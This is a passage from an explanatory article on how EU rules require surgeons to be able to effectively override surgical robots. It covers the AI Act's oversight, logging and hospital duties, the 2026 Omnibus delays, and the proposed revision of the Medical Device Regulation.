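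The general standard also requires equipment to remain safe after any single fault. For example, a broken wire in the stop button should not leave the surgeon unable to stop the robot while it is stitching. One solution is a circuit that must carry current for the robot to move, so a break in the wire stops the arm.

### Whether a legal power to override is enough

A law can require a surgical robot to have a stop button without ensuring that the surgeon has time to use it. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues warn that surgical robots can cause harm that people "cannot necessarily correct or oversee". They also argue that responsibility becomes less clear as the surgeon's role shifts from operating to supervising. A badly designed oversight rule could make this worse by letting a manufacturer cite the unused button to blame the surgeon for an injury she had no time to prevent.

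Even if the robot were slowed down, the surgeon would still have to recognise a bad stitch. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one expert says people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how a model reached its result.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than a stop button. The surgeon must also be able to understand the robot, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and remain aware of automation bias. The requirement about understanding could make a real difference. If the robot had to display the needle's path before moving, for example, the surgeon could reject a bad path before the needle entered the tissue.

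The part about automation bias is weaker, because clinicians in experiments still followed wrong advice after researchers warned them about the bias. A manufacturer could add a warning to the manual and claim to have dealt with the problem. Regulators should instead ask for evidence that surgeons catch the robot's errors, including subtle ones.

The strongest answer to the objection is the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively". If 5 of 15 surgeons in a test stopped the needle too late, the manufacturer would find it hard to argue that oversight was effective, even though the robot had a stop button. The same test could therefore support both an FDA application and an assessment in the EU.

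Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and level of autonomy. If surgeons can't react fast enough, the manufacturer should slow the system or add protection that works without them. In a commentary on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University recommends using models of the individual patient to keep a robot within protective boundaries. He also calls for shared situational awareness between the surgeon and the robot, which would help the surgeon see when a boundary is in the wrong place.

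### Logs and the hospital's duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help identify risks, let the manufacturer monitor the system after sale and let the hospital monitor it in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain at minimum only for certain biometric identification systems, so it doesn't explicitly require a medical robot to record an override.

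A stop that prevents an injury is presumably relevant to identifying risks, so the log should include it. But a manufacturer might record only the time of the button press, and not when the needle stopped or when the thread went slack.

Under Article 19, manufacturers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, here the hospitals that use the system. Six months is too short for many surgical injuries. One of the Singapore knee patients had revision surgery after 20 months, and a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them by then. For surgical robots, a suitable period would be at least as long as patients have to bring a claim.

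Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that forbade its surgeons to interrupt the robot would probably breach this rule, because the surgeons would lack the authority to intervene. The hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the robot as instructed is dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

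The Omnibus weakened a more general training duty, under which organisations had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support its development. The requirement in Article 26 is more relevant to overriding because it concerns the people who supervise a high-risk system.

### Dates and proposed changes in the EU

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Paul, Weiss gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The deadline for medical devices was previously 2 August 2027. A robot on the market before the new date will generally not have to comply unless its design changes significantly.

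The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate product law, but only where the product law gives equivalent protection. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user errors, which overlaps with Article 14 of the AI Act. But the MDR has no comparable article on human oversight, so the Commission would find it hard to justify removing the requirement for a safe stop as duplication.

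A separate proposal would go much further. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the MDR after an evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Medical devices would stay within the scope of the AI Act but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Commission could add specific requirements for them later.

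Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects to a similar change that members of the European Parliament considered for the Omnibus. The group argues that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law would not solve this problem. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, wanted one compliance procedure for both laws. The Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of requirements in the Omnibus, so the dispute has moved to the revision of the MDR.

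Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that revision on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants hospitals and other health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. According to the article, the full Parliament was expected to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it could negotiate the final text with the Council.

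Simpler paperwork need not weaken the surgeon's override if the tailored rules keep the substance of Article 14. But those rules could rely too much on hospitals, which can't add a safe stop to a robot that the manufacturer built without one.
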